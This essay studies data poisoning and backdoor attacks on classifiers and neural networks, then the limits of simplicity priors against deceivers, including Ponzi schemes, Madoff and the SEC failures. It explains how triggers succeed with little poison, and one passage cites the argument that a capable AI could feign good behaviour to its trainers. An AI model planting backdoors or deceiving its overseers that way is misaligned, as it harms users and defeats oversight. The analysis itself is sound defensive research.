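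A limit on the size of the weights can also expose an attack. Suppose a straight boundary can separate the clean examples with a gap of at least γ on each side, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. Manoj and Blum consider a linear classifier that must score at least +1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. They limit the length of its weight vector to 1/γ, which is just enough to fit the clean data. Moving an input by γ then changes its score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1. To learn the backdoor, the classifier would have to let the trigger change a score from at least +1 to at most −1, a change of at least 2. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier fits the training data, and the defender can treat this failure as a sign of an attack.

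The researchers extend the idea to adversarial training. The learner must know in advance what kinds of trigger are possible, so that it can look for a rule that stays correct under all of them. Given enough data, it either finds a rule that resists the backdoor or fails on the training set, which reveals the tampering. When the researchers tried this on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poisoned examples.

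### How complexity affects the damage

Memorization capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but not how much harm a given amount of poison can do. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) answers the second question for a related attack that doesn't use a trigger. The attacker knows which input the learner will have to classify and replaces up to a share p of the training examples to make the learner misclassify it. A loan applicant might poison a bank's data this way.

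The result depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity. It is the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way, and the memorization capacity never exceeds it. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable error is proportional to d × p. More exactly, some learner keeps its error below a fixed multiple of d × p whatever the source of the data. For all but trivial classes, there is a source of data on which an attacker can push every learner's error up to a smaller multiple of d × p, or to 1 per cent if that is less. The result assumes that some rule in the class is perfect and that there are at least 1/p training examples, since with fewer the attacker couldn't change even one.

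The learner that achieves this divides its n examples into about 7pn blocks, trains a classifier on each block and takes a majority vote. The attacker can alter only pn examples, and so can spoil at most one block in seven. For the vote to be wrong, more than a third of all the classifiers would have to be wrong without any interference. Each block has about 1/(7p) examples, and a good classifier trained on m examples has an error rate of roughly d/m, or 7dp here. The error rate grows with p because more poison forces the learner to use smaller blocks, and with d because a more complex class is harder to learn from a small block.

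If we ignore the constants, an attacker who controls one example in 1,000 can cause an error rate of about 1 per cent when the VC dimension d is 10 and 10 per cent when d is 100. The theorem guarantees nothing once d reaches 1,000, and neural networks usually have far higher VC dimensions than that. This doesn't prove that they must fail, because the theorem's lower bound concerns the worst possible source of data.

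The damage can be greater when no rule in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can then push any deterministic learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a learner can do better by choosing its rule at random, favouring rules that make fewer training errors. This learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by about √(dp), which is nearly the best that any learner can guarantee. If d is 100 and the attacker controls one example in 10,000, dp is 1 per cent but √(dp) is 10 per cent.

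A strict learner may well be in this position, because a smaller class is less likely to include a perfect rule. With the same amount of poison, reducing d from 100 to 25 would cut the extra error from 10 percentage points to 5. The change would be worthwhile only if the best rule in the smaller class were less than 5 points worse than the best rule in the larger one.

### Small weights as protection against shifted data

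In practice, most learners add a penalty for complexity to the training error, a method called regularisation, rather than excluding complex rules outright. The most common penalty grows with the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for one standard kind of linear classifier, training with this penalty is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who shifts the data.

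The classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w is its list of weights. An example whose label y is +1 or −1 adds a loss of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

which is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. Now let an adversary move the training inputs by any distances that add up to at most c. Moving an input by a distance t changes its score by at most t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and changes its loss by no more than that. All the moves together can therefore raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖.

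The adversary can reach this maximum if at least one training example is already on the wrong side of the boundary. Any further move in the wrong direction adds to that example's loss at the full rate, so the adversary uses the whole distance c on it. This gives

worst-case loss = ordinary loss + c‖w‖.

Preparing for the worst shift is therefore the same as training normally with a penalty on the weights, where the strength of the penalty is c, the total distance the adversary can move the data. If the weight vector has length 2 and c is 3, the adversary can add 6 to the loss, and halving the weights would halve that increase.

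The two sides are equal only if no straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly. Otherwise, the right-hand side is an upper limit. The result is also limited to changes to the inputs, whereas the attacker in Manoj and Blum's model adds new examples with false labels. A weight penalty may still help against such an attacker, but this proof doesn't show it.

Kinds of simplicity also differ in the protection they give. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero and leaves a model with few features. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that this method, too, is equivalent to preparing for worst-case disturbances. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that the best strategy under such disturbances is to rely only on the most stable features. But Xu and colleagues also proved that using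 few features conflicts with another kind of stability, in which changing one training example hardly affects the result. For example, if two features carry almost the same information, a single example may decide which one the model keeps. An attacker who can alter only a few examples might exploit this.

### How strong to make the penalty

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested weight penalties against attackers who add false examples. In one small demonstration, they trained a linear classifier on 32 points plus one poisoned point. The poisoned point could move the boundary a long way without a penalty, but barely moved it when a penalty was used.

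The main experiments used linear classifiers and small neural networks on three tasks with two classes each, such as telling a handwritten 0 from an 8. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 of the 5,000 training examples and tried to raise the overall error. The attacker knew the model, the data and how the learner set its penalty.

Without a penalty, the learner's error rose sharply under attack. In the linear classifiers, a penalty chosen to suit clean data did little better. A very strong penalty kept the error fairly steady but made the model too simple to do well on clean data, especially at telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. The best results came from adjusting the penalty to minimise the error on a small trusted set of 500 or 1,000 examples. The error then rose only moderately under attack, and the penalty didn't reduce accuracy on clean data.

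The penalty chosen in this way grew with the amount of poison before levelling off, so no single strength suited every situation. The penalty helped neural networks more than it helped linear classifiers, which fits the view that attackers exploit spare capacity. Within the networks, the penalty rose fastest in the later layers. Poisoning also led linear models to rely on less relevant features, and a penalty reduced this effect. A larger trusted set didn't always help, partly because the attacker could see it too.

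These experiments are good practical evidence for strengthening the preference against attacks meant to make a model less accurate. They are less relevant to backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary examples almost unchanged. If the learner's penalty is set by its error on clean trusted examples, a backdoor would give no reason to raise it. The method also relies on data known to be genuine, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the results.

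### Why learned features make backdoors cheaper

Seddik and Seddik (2026) give more direct evidence about backdoors in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*. They calculated how strong a trigger must be for a given share of poisoned data. A trigger's strength is how far it moves an input, which determines how visible it is. In their model, each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker takes a share p of one class, moves those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. Because p refers to one class, a p of 1 per cent means half a per cent of the whole training set is poisoned.

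The learner is a single artificial neuron that computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and classifies an input by the sign of the result. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to inputs that lie far out in the direction u, and β sets how strongly. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear version, in which β is always zero, with a version that learns features, in which u points towards the trigger and training sets β.

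In the linear version, the poisoned points tilt the classifier towards the trigger in proportion to pα, the amount of poison times the size of the shift. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α in the same direction, which changes its score in proportion to pα². To be equally successful with less poison, the attacker has to keep pα² constant, so α must scale as p^(−1/2).

In the version that learns features, training sets β in proportion to pα², because the squared term responds to the square of the shift. The neuron squares the shift again when an input with the trigger arrives, so the score changes in proportion to pα² × α² = pα⁴. To keep the same effect as p falls, the trigger has to grow only as p^(−1/4). If the attacker cuts p by a factor of 100, the linear model requires a trigger √100 = 10 times as strong, while the model that learns features requires one only about 3.2 times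 as strong, the fourth root of 100.

These formulas hold when p is small and the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. In both versions, poisoning has almost no effect on clean accuracy, and the attack success rate approaches the same maximum, somewhat below 100 per cent. A model that learns features reaches that maximum with less poisoning. Seddik and Seddik suggest that this helps to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training data.

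The neuron doesn't have to match the trigger's direction exactly. When p is 1 per cent, the squared term becomes the easier route for the attacker once u has about a third of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger, and at 0.01 per cent, about a tenth is enough. When the researchers trained u in a simple case, its overlap was roughly 0.6 to 0.95 of the maximum.

They tested the theory on artificial data and on three pairs of image classes. The table gives their results with p at 1 per cent.

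| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success, strength 1 | Attack success, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Linear | 93% | 8% | 33% |
| Artificial | Learns features | 93% | 8% | 70% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | Linear | 85% | 15% | 59% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | Learns features | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or coat | Linear | 94% | 7% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or coat | Learns features | 97% | 95% | 99% |
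| CIFAR-10, ship or bird | Linear | 66% | 33% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, ship or bird | Learns features | 71% | 53% | 99% |

At strength 1 on MNIST, the attack succeeded 15 per cent of the time against the linear model and 97 per cent against the other model. The linear model also got 15 per cent of clean inputs wrong, so the trigger probably had almost no effect on it.

That contrast probably overstates the effect of learning features. The researchers trained these models on 10,000 points sampled to match the average and spread of each class, not on the pictures themselves. They also gave the neuron the trigger's direction instead of making it find one. The theory predicts nearly equal clean accuracy for the two models, but on MNIST they differ by 12 percentage points, so something else must separate them. The artificial data allow a fairer comparison because the clean accuracies match. There the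 two models were equally safe at strength 1, and at strength 5 the figures were 33 and 70 per cent. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with its features frozen and again with its features free to change. The network that could learn features was easier to backdoor at every share of poison they tried, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to their single neuron.

### What a stricter learner gives up

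The MNIST results also illustrate the main objection to strictness, that a model too restricted to learn the trigger may be too restricted to do its task well. The linear model resisted the weak trigger but made five times as many mistakes on clean inputs. The shallow networks that lost less accuracy to availability attacks had the same drawback.

Part of the difficulty is that real tasks have exceptions too. Manoj and Blum cite research suggesting that many datasets contain a large share of unusual examples, which a model must memorise to do well on new data. A learner that tells swans from bears mostly by colour needs an exception for polar bears. If polar bears are rare in its training data, a penalty strong enough to stop it from learning a backdoor may also stop it from learning that exception, since the two can have similar code lengths.

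A stronger preference for simplicity can also do harm if the planted hypothesis is a shortcut instead of an addition to the true rule. In the invented example of a 50-bit shortcut and a 500-bit true rule, doubling the penalty per bit would delay the switch to the true rule from 4,500 examples to 9,000. The argument about spare capacity doesn't apply there, because the shortcut needs less capacity than the true rule.

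Seddik and Seddik's results may also reveal little about simplicity, because a network can learn features and still have a strong simplicity bias. The networks that Shah and colleagues studied learned features, yet they ignored everything except the simplest one. Conversely, the theory treats some very flexible models as equivalent to linear ones. Kernel methods, for example, compare inputs using a fixed formula and can often fit almost any labelling of their training data. In this theory, an attacker needs the stronger trigger against them because their features can't adapt to the poison during training. A more direct test of strictness would let the neuron learn its features and add a penalty on β, then measure how much stronger the trigger would have to be and how much the penalty would reduce clean accuracy.

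## The case for using more evidence: Ponzi schemes and false reputations

People who trust a Ponzi scheme because it has always paid are applying a sensible rule to facts that the operator chose. If they consider only the payment record, the simplest hypothesis is that the payments will continue. But they also know that high, steady returns are rare, that some people lie for money, and that an operator can pay early investors with later investors' money. The simplest account of all these facts may be that the scheme is a fraud.

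Advocates of this view would keep the preference for simplicity equally strong but apply it to everything the learner knows. On the payment record alone, fraud is the longer explanation to encode, because it adds a secret scheme to a plain series of payments. But an investor who already knows about greed, lies and earlier swindles needs few extra bits to describe one more swindler. A fund manager who beats the market every year takes more bits to describe, because he would be an exception to most of what the investor knows about markets.

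Using more evidence also helps when the planted hypothesis fits every example. In a Ponzi scheme, another year of payments would only repeat the pattern, but evidence from a source the operator doesn't control can contradict the hypothesis.

### Honesty and fraud as rival explanations

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), a writer on AI risk, sets out the argument in *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about an invented fund called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144 per cent of the original sum, or 20 per cent growth a year. The fund's spokesperson urges the audience to trust this record and ignore theories about the owner's motives and accounts, which nobody can see. The spokesperson says that expecting another 144 per cent is plain observation, while predicting a collapse is speculation.

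An epistemologist, someone who studies how people can justify their beliefs, replies that no prediction follows from the past payments alone. People need some theory to predict later payments from earlier ones. They can't see whether the owner is honest, and either an honest or a dishonest owner would have made the payments so far. The record is also incomplete, since it covers only investors who took their money out.

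The spokesperson then complains that nobody could refute the fraud theory, because it allows for either payment or collapse in the next two years. The epistemologist responds with the example of a coin found in the street. The claim that it always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

A scientist in the dialogue suggests a compromise of extending a pattern only to circumstances like those in which people observed it. But circumstances also differ between a Ponzi scheme's early period, when the operator pays investors, and its later period, when the operator keeps the money, so people still have to argue about which differences matter.

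The epistemologist concedes that if the list of payments were the only data, another 144 per cent would be the best prediction. The same reasoning justifies expecting an electron to have the same mass next year. However, electrons have no known parts, and nothing else we know suggests their mass will change. A fund consists of people and bank accounts, and investors know a good deal about both. The formal version of Occam's razor therefore can't settle the matter by counting the assumptions in each theory of the fund, so investors have to ask which kinds of people and businesses are common.

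Yudkowsky applies the argument to AI. He holds that the good behaviour of present models doesn't show that much more capable ones would behave well, since a capable enough model with bad aims could show its trainers what they wanted to see. One reader replied that this refutes only a weak argument for optimism, and that if today's systems are easy to steer, that is at least some evidence about later ones.

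### How much ten good years prove

The dialogue doesn't say how much confidence a good record should give an investor. Bayes' rule can answer that once the investor has put numbers on the two hypotheses. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that among new funds promising high and perfectly steady returns, frauds are ten times as common as honest funds that can keep the promise. An honest fund pays every year, and a fraud survives each year with probability 0.8. Each year of payments then multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.8. After ten years they are

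10 × 0.8^10 = 1.07 to 1,

so fraud is still slightly more likely than honesty.

| Years of payments | Odds of fraud to honesty | Probability of fraud | Chance of collapse in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 18% |
| 5 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | 15% |
| 10 | 1.07 to 1 | 52% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.35 to 1 | 26% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.12 to 1 | 10% | 2% |

The record counts for so little because both hypotheses predict it. Each year of payments provides about a third of a bit of evidence for honesty, and the investor needs more than three bits to cancel the initial odds in favour of fraud. If frauds were more likely to survive, with a probability of 0.95 each year, ten years of payments would leave the odds at 6 to 1 in favour of fraud. If the probability were 0.5, the same record would make the odds about 100 to 1 in favour of honesty.

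The survival rate also depends partly on the investors. The more people trust the record, the more new money comes in, and the longer the operator can keep paying. One reply to Yudkowsky's post adds that such schemes grow exponentially, so people are likely to encounter them near their peak. If the number of new investors doubles every year, about half of all investors join in the final year. A scheme may therefore pay reliably for most of its life and still ruin most of its investors.

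Another kind of evidence can change the odds much faster. Suppose an honest fund always passes a certain check and a fraud passes it only 5 per cent of the time. Passing the check then divides the odds of fraud by 20. It would take more than 13 years of payments to reduce the odds that much.

### Deceivers who tell the truth first

In the calculation, a fraud collapses at a random time, but a deceiver who can choose the time is harder to detect. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). An adviser knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, and the two meet repeatedly. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Some decisions matter much more than others, and after each one the decision-maker finds out whether the advice was true.

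An enemy who lies gives up the chance to mislead the decision-maker later, so a lie is worthwhile only if the gain from it exceeds the value of being believed in future. The enemy therefore keeps a good reputation by telling the truth when little is at stake, and uses that reputation to make a lie effective when the stakes are high enough.

Advice on small matters therefore reveals little about motives. Suppose the decision-maker is 80 per cent sure that the adviser is a friend. If an enemy would also be certain to tell the truth, true advice leaves that figure at 80 per cent, however often it is given. If an enemy would lie half the time, true advice raises it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89 per cent. True advice is stronger evidence of friendship when an enemy would have been more tempted to lie. An investor who has got back a few small sums has learned little about whether a large one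 will be returned.

Sobel's decision-maker reasons perfectly and knows that an enemy may behave this way, but can still lose. When the adviser is probably a friend, following the advice may be the best choice, and an enemy can exploit that.

David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010) studies victims who reason less well. These victims know how each type of person behaves on average, but not how that behaviour changes with the situation. They adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know, which is that each type behaves the same way everywhere. This resembles what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and neglect their circumstances.

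An invented example shows how a deceiver can exploit a victim who knows only average behaviour. Over ten rounds, honest advisers always tell the truth, while deceivers tell the truth in the first five and lie in the last five. The victim believes that a deceiver lies half the time in any round, so each true statement seems twice as likely to come from an honest adviser as from a deceiver. If the odds started even, five true statements raise them to 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favour of honesty, just before the lies begin. A victim who knew about the timing would have kept the odds even through those five rounds. The victim's theory is simple and its averages are correct, but it leaves out the timing that the deceiver relies on.

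There is also experimental evidence that people tend to settle on a simple rule before they learn its exceptions. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them and the wrong answer for the other two. Participants learned by trial and error over five blocks of 48 trials.

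When the bugs came in a mixed order, 48 per cent of participants were following the simple rule by the third block, and only 25 per cent had learned the exceptions as well. In the first block, participants got 44 per cent of the exceptions right, worse than guessing, as one would expect if many were applying the simple rule to every bug. The researchers also varied the order without changing how often each bug appeared. The table shows how participants sorted the bugs in a final test.

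| Order of training | Used the rule and its exceptions | Used the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 30% |
| Exceptions rare at first, then more common | 65% | 22% |
| Exceptions common at first, then rarer | 19% | 57% |

People who started with the simple rule didn't get stuck on it if exceptions became common later. When exceptions became rarer instead, most people ended up following the simple rule alone, even though they had seen as many exceptions as everyone else. Someone who controls only the order of the evidence can therefore influence what people conclude from it. Small neural networks trained on the same sequences showed a similar pattern.

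But nobody was trying to deceive the participants, and they had dozens of chances to learn from their mistakes. The experiment supports the claim that people have a simplicity bias, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a fraud, where the exception may come only once and cost them everything they invested.

### What Madoff's investors and regulators could have checked

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme worth billions of dollars. Much of the money came through feeder funds, which collected it from investors and passed it to him. One of these funds, Fairfield Sentry, reported gains in 198 of 215 months, according to a count by Sherwood News. Its worst monthly loss was 0.64 per cent.

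Madoff said that he bought shares in large American companies and protected them with options, a strategy called split-strike conversion. Some options would limit his losses if the market fell. He would pay for these by selling others, which gave up his gains above a certain point. Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, tested what this strategy would have earned. They simulated an investor who held the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and each month bought and sold options that took effect if the index moved by 5 per cent.

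| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average yearly return | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated split-strike strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 with dividends reinvested | 9.64% | 14.28% |

Volatility measures how widely returns vary around their average. The reported average return was plausible, but the returns were far too steady. Fairfield Sentry's Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the volatility, was 2.47, compared with 0.657 for the simulation. The simulation also overstated the strategy's return, which fell by about five percentage points a year when Bernard and Boyle used more realistic option prices. They calculated that under ordinary assumptions the strategy's correlation with the market should exceed 0.73, but a 2005 complaint to the regulator put the actual figure at 0.3.

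Bernard and Boyle also applied a performance measure designed by other researchers to resist manipulation by fund managers. It ranked Fairfield Sentry above both the index and the simulated strategy, and the gap was largest for the most cautious investors. The measure used only the reported returns and the return on a safe investment, so applying a better measure to the fund's own figures made the fraud look more attractive. Comparing the reported returns with what the strategy could produce exposed the problem.

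If monthly returns follow a bell curve, a month as steady as Fairfield Sentry's is on average about 2.7 times as likely under a process with the reported volatility as under one with the simulated volatility. By this rough calculation, the odds against the claimed strategy would exceed 100,000 to 1 after a year. An investor who checks only whether the fund paid gets weak evidence of honesty from this record, but its steadiness is very strong evidence against Madoff's account of how he earned the money.

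This still wouldn't prove that he was running a Ponzi scheme. In *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*, a 2001 article in the trade publication MAR/Hedge, traders and money managers questioned how the returns could be so consistent, though not necessarily whether he had earned them. Examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered a hidden motive but mistakenly suspected front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes those orders cause. Counting the shares could have distinguished front-running from a Ponzi scheme, because a front-runner would have owned real shares and Madoff's clients owned almost none.

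The SEC had many reasons to make that count. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarises the findings of the SEC's inspector general, who investigates the agency's own conduct. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and knew of two sceptical articles. One complaint listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations, but never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. The inspector general's full report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), concludes that proper follow-up at any time from June 1992 could have exposed Madoff.

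Several of the failures came from trusting evidence that Madoff controlled. In 1992, the SEC suspected one of his associates of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the associate's customers got their money back. It doesn't seem to have considered that Madoff might have repaid them with other clients' money. Examiners also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds American shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking another independent body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.

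In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository and expected them to call the depository the following Monday, but nobody did. He later recalled having thought it was "the end game, over", in remarks reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

The follow-up report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), shows what such a check would have found. Madoff's trade confirmations listed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies for Fairfield Sentry on 26 January 2005. The depository's records for his firm showed 90,200 shares in the same companies, about 0.25% of that number, and most of those probably belonged to another part of his business.

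The failed examinations also helped Madoff find new victims. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. Passing an examination is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a fraud would have failed it. Because the examiners relied largely on Madoff's own answers and documents, a careful fraud was likely to pass, so his passing should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Some private firms had less power than the SEC to demand information, but they asked how he could trade so many options when nobody seemed to be on the other side of the trades, and decided not to invest.

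### When suspicion goes too far

The main weakness of this approach is that anyone can imagine a hidden motive for anyone else. If a good record might be part of a plot, then no record can establish trust, and a suspicious investor will turn down honest funds as well as frauds. An adversary could also exploit this, for instance by persuading investors that a regulator's warnings come from jealous rivals. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post jokes that since lies are common and lucrative offers are usually scams, the S&P 500 must be a scam too, and the only safe course is to bury gold in the garden.

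Base rates partly answer the spokesperson's argument. Said Achmiz, another of Yudkowsky's readers, argued that people who offered such lucrative deals in the past were usually cheats, so the spokesperson's own principle, that the future will resemble the past, predicts fraud. A critic objected that it takes judgement to compare the fund with other lucrative offers instead of with its own past payments. Achmiz thought common sense was usually enough to choose the right comparison. Martin Randall added that the spokesperson's argument fails if several comparisons are possible, because the same principle then leads to contradictory predictions. But Randall would invest in a world where no such offer had ever turned out to be a scam.

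According to Yudkowsky, base rates should be used alone only when there is one defensible group of past cases to compare with, and the new case is as similar to those cases as they are to each other. Few investments meet both conditions, so base rates usually give starting odds that other evidence must adjust.

Incentives help show which hidden motives deserve attention. A Ponzi scheme's operator has a clear reason to pay early investors, since the payments attract larger sums. Faking the S&P 500 would require stock exchanges, hundreds of companies and many rival investors to maintain the same lie, even though some of them would profit from exposing it. Each extra conspirator takes more bits to describe. The strongest case against Madoff was short, requiring little more than a comparison of two numbers. A longer argument about motives deserves less trust, because seven independent steps that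 are each 90 per cent likely to be right have only a 48 per cent chance of all being right.

An explanation based on a hidden motive should also predict something that an honest explanation doesn't, and the best tests are ones a fraud would probably fail. Suppose a fraud fails a test 95 per cent of the time and an honest fund fails it 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because of clerical errors. A failure then multiplies the odds of fraud by 9.5, so odds of 10 to 1 would rise to 95 to 1. But if only 1 in 100 funds of this kind is a fraud, a single failure raises the probability of fraud to about 9 per cent, which justifies a second test but not an accusation. If the fund also fails a second, independent test with the same failure rates, the probability rises to about 48 per cent.

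Similarly, the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners be required to check a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud. The SEC's examinations office accepted this and the report's other 36 recommendations. Examiners can follow this rule without guessing what a fund manager is thinking, and an honest manager can pass the check.

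Some claims are harder to check. Madoff's statements often showed Fairfield Sentry's money in US Treasury bills, which institutions abroad could have held outside the SEC's supervision. He also told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. The examiners could have noticed that too few people traded American shares at those hours for this to be plausible, but they would have needed help from foreign institutions to prove it false. An investor without access to those institutions' records may have no independent evidence to add, and must then decide how much to risk on a hypothesis they can't verify.

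## The case for keeping the prior and acting with more caution

An investor who can't check a fund's accounts has to decide how much to invest based on how likely the fund is to collapse and how much they would lose if it did. Advocates of caution leave the learner's probabilities unchanged and try to reduce the losses from wrong predictions. They argue that a simplicity prior already limits how often an adversary can fool the learner, so the learner should instead stake less on each prediction.

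### How the prior limits mistakes

Hutter's bound on a learner's total error has a counterpart for the number of mistakes. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s follows a rule of L bits, which has the usual starting weight of 2^-L. At each step, the learner predicts the symbol to which it gives the higher probability. When it is wrong, it has given the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can't fall below 2^-L, because the true rule predicts every symbol correctly and so contributes its full starting weight. The learner therefore makes at most L mistakes, however long the sequence is. An adversary who wants to cause 500 mistakes needs a rule of at least 500 bits.

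Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that no learner can expect to do better on binary sequences, because each symbol reveals only one bit about the source.

Solomonoff prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies this method to every computable source, meaning every source whose probabilities a program could calculate. A source's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest such program, and its weight is 2^-K. If the source is partly random, even a perfect predictor makes mistakes, so Solomonoff measured the gap between the probability that the learner gives to a 1 and the true probability. He proved that the squares of these gaps, added up over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most

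(ln 2 / 2) × K,

or about 0.35 × K. (Chernov and colleagues give ln 2 × K because they count the gap for both symbols.) For a 500-bit source, the total is at most 173. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to it, so on average the learner's probabilities can be off by that much at no more than about 17,300 steps.

The bound requires the source to be computable, which includes any adversary who follows a fixed procedure that a computer could carry out, with or without coin tosses. It applies to the total averaged over the sequences that the source might produce, so the learner may do worse on an unlucky one.

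Prediction with expert advice makes no assumption about the source. It treats each hypothesis as an expert, combines the experts' forecasts, and compares the learner with the best of them. The usual measure is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened. An outcome with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an outcome with a probability of one in a million costs about 20. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the expert's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that for an expert with starting weight w, the regret never exceeds −log₂ w. With weights of 2^-L, this gives

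regret ≤ L bits

on every sequence. The proof takes one line: the learner's combined probability for the data is at least w times the expert's, so the two losses differ by at most −log₂ w. An adversary may choose each symbol after seeing the learner's forecast, and the learner will still never fall more than 20 bits behind a 20-bit expert, whether the game lasts ten steps or ten billion. However, the guarantee is only relative. If all the experts trust a fraud, the learner can lose as much as they do.

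### Why a fixed preference helps

The bounds limit the damage but don't explain why a learner should prefer simple hypotheses. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) rejects the idea that simplicity is a sign of truth, because a rule that always favours the simple answer favours the same answer whatever the truth is. He argues instead that preferring simplicity leads to the truth with the fewest forced changes of mind.

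His main example is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. It will emit only finitely many, but nobody knows how many or when it will stop. A scientist has to work out the total. One who prefers simplicity counts only the particles seen so far, and so changes the answer at most once for each new particle. Suppose two particles have appeared and a rival guesses three. If no more appear for a long time, the rival must eventually go back to two or risk being wrong forever. If a third particle then appears, the rival has to return to three. That makes two changes for the rival, while the scientist who said two until the third particle appeared has changed once.

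Kelly compares the preference for simplicity to directions from a small-town resident who sends every lost driver to the same motorway entrance. The advice saves drivers from turning back later, even though the resident doesn't know where any of them is going.

This is a worst-case argument, in which nature acts like an opponent who chooses when each particle appears, so it supports keeping the preference when facing an adversary. Kelly calls one answer simpler than another if data that fit the first can never rule out the second. A machine that has emitted two particles may always emit a third, so two is a simpler answer than three. But this is a different idea of simplicity from description length, which Kelly criticises because it depends on arbitrary choices of programming language and data encoding.

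The argument also gives every change of mind equal weight and doesn't limit how long a wrong answer may last. Kelly gives the example of using a standard statistical method that penalises extra parameters to determine which of two averages differ from zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. After about 200 observations, the method starts to give the answer that both are zero. At around 30,000 the answer changes to only one being zero, and it takes millions of observations to reach the correct answer, that neither is. Someone who made a large bet after 10,000 observations would have relied on a false answer, although the method was working as intended.

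In *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) offer another reason for a fixed preference. Their learner predicts a 0 or a 1 at each step by choosing a theory that fits everything so far. If fit is its only criterion, it does no better than chance. But if it ranks the theories in advance and always uses the highest-ranked one that still fits, it will eventually predict correctly every time, provided that the true theory is on the list and only finitely many rank above it. This is because the data will eventually refute every higher-ranked theory that makes a mistake.

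Many rankings not based on simplicity also work, provided that no theory has infinitely many others above it. A ranking that always puts theories predicting a 1 ahead of those predicting a 0 breaks this condition. If the data are all 0s, a learner using it predicts a 1 every time and is never right. The result is therefore a reason to keep a suitable ranking, whether or not it is based on simplicity. A learner that rearranged its theories every time it suspected a trick might never reach the true one.

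Noise makes the method easier to defeat. Suppose that each symbol is a 1 with a probability of 90 per cent, and the learner uses the highest-ranked theory that has been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a group of highly ranked theories that take turns failing. The theory in use predicts a 0, while the others predict a 1 and improve their records. When the theory in use falls below 80 per cent, another replaces it and starts predicting 0s. The learner therefore keeps predicting 0s and is right only 10 per cent of the time, even though each theory had a good record when adopted. To prevent this, Gilboa and Samuelson have the learner favour theories that have kept up a good record over a long period.

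### What a real learner can't achieve

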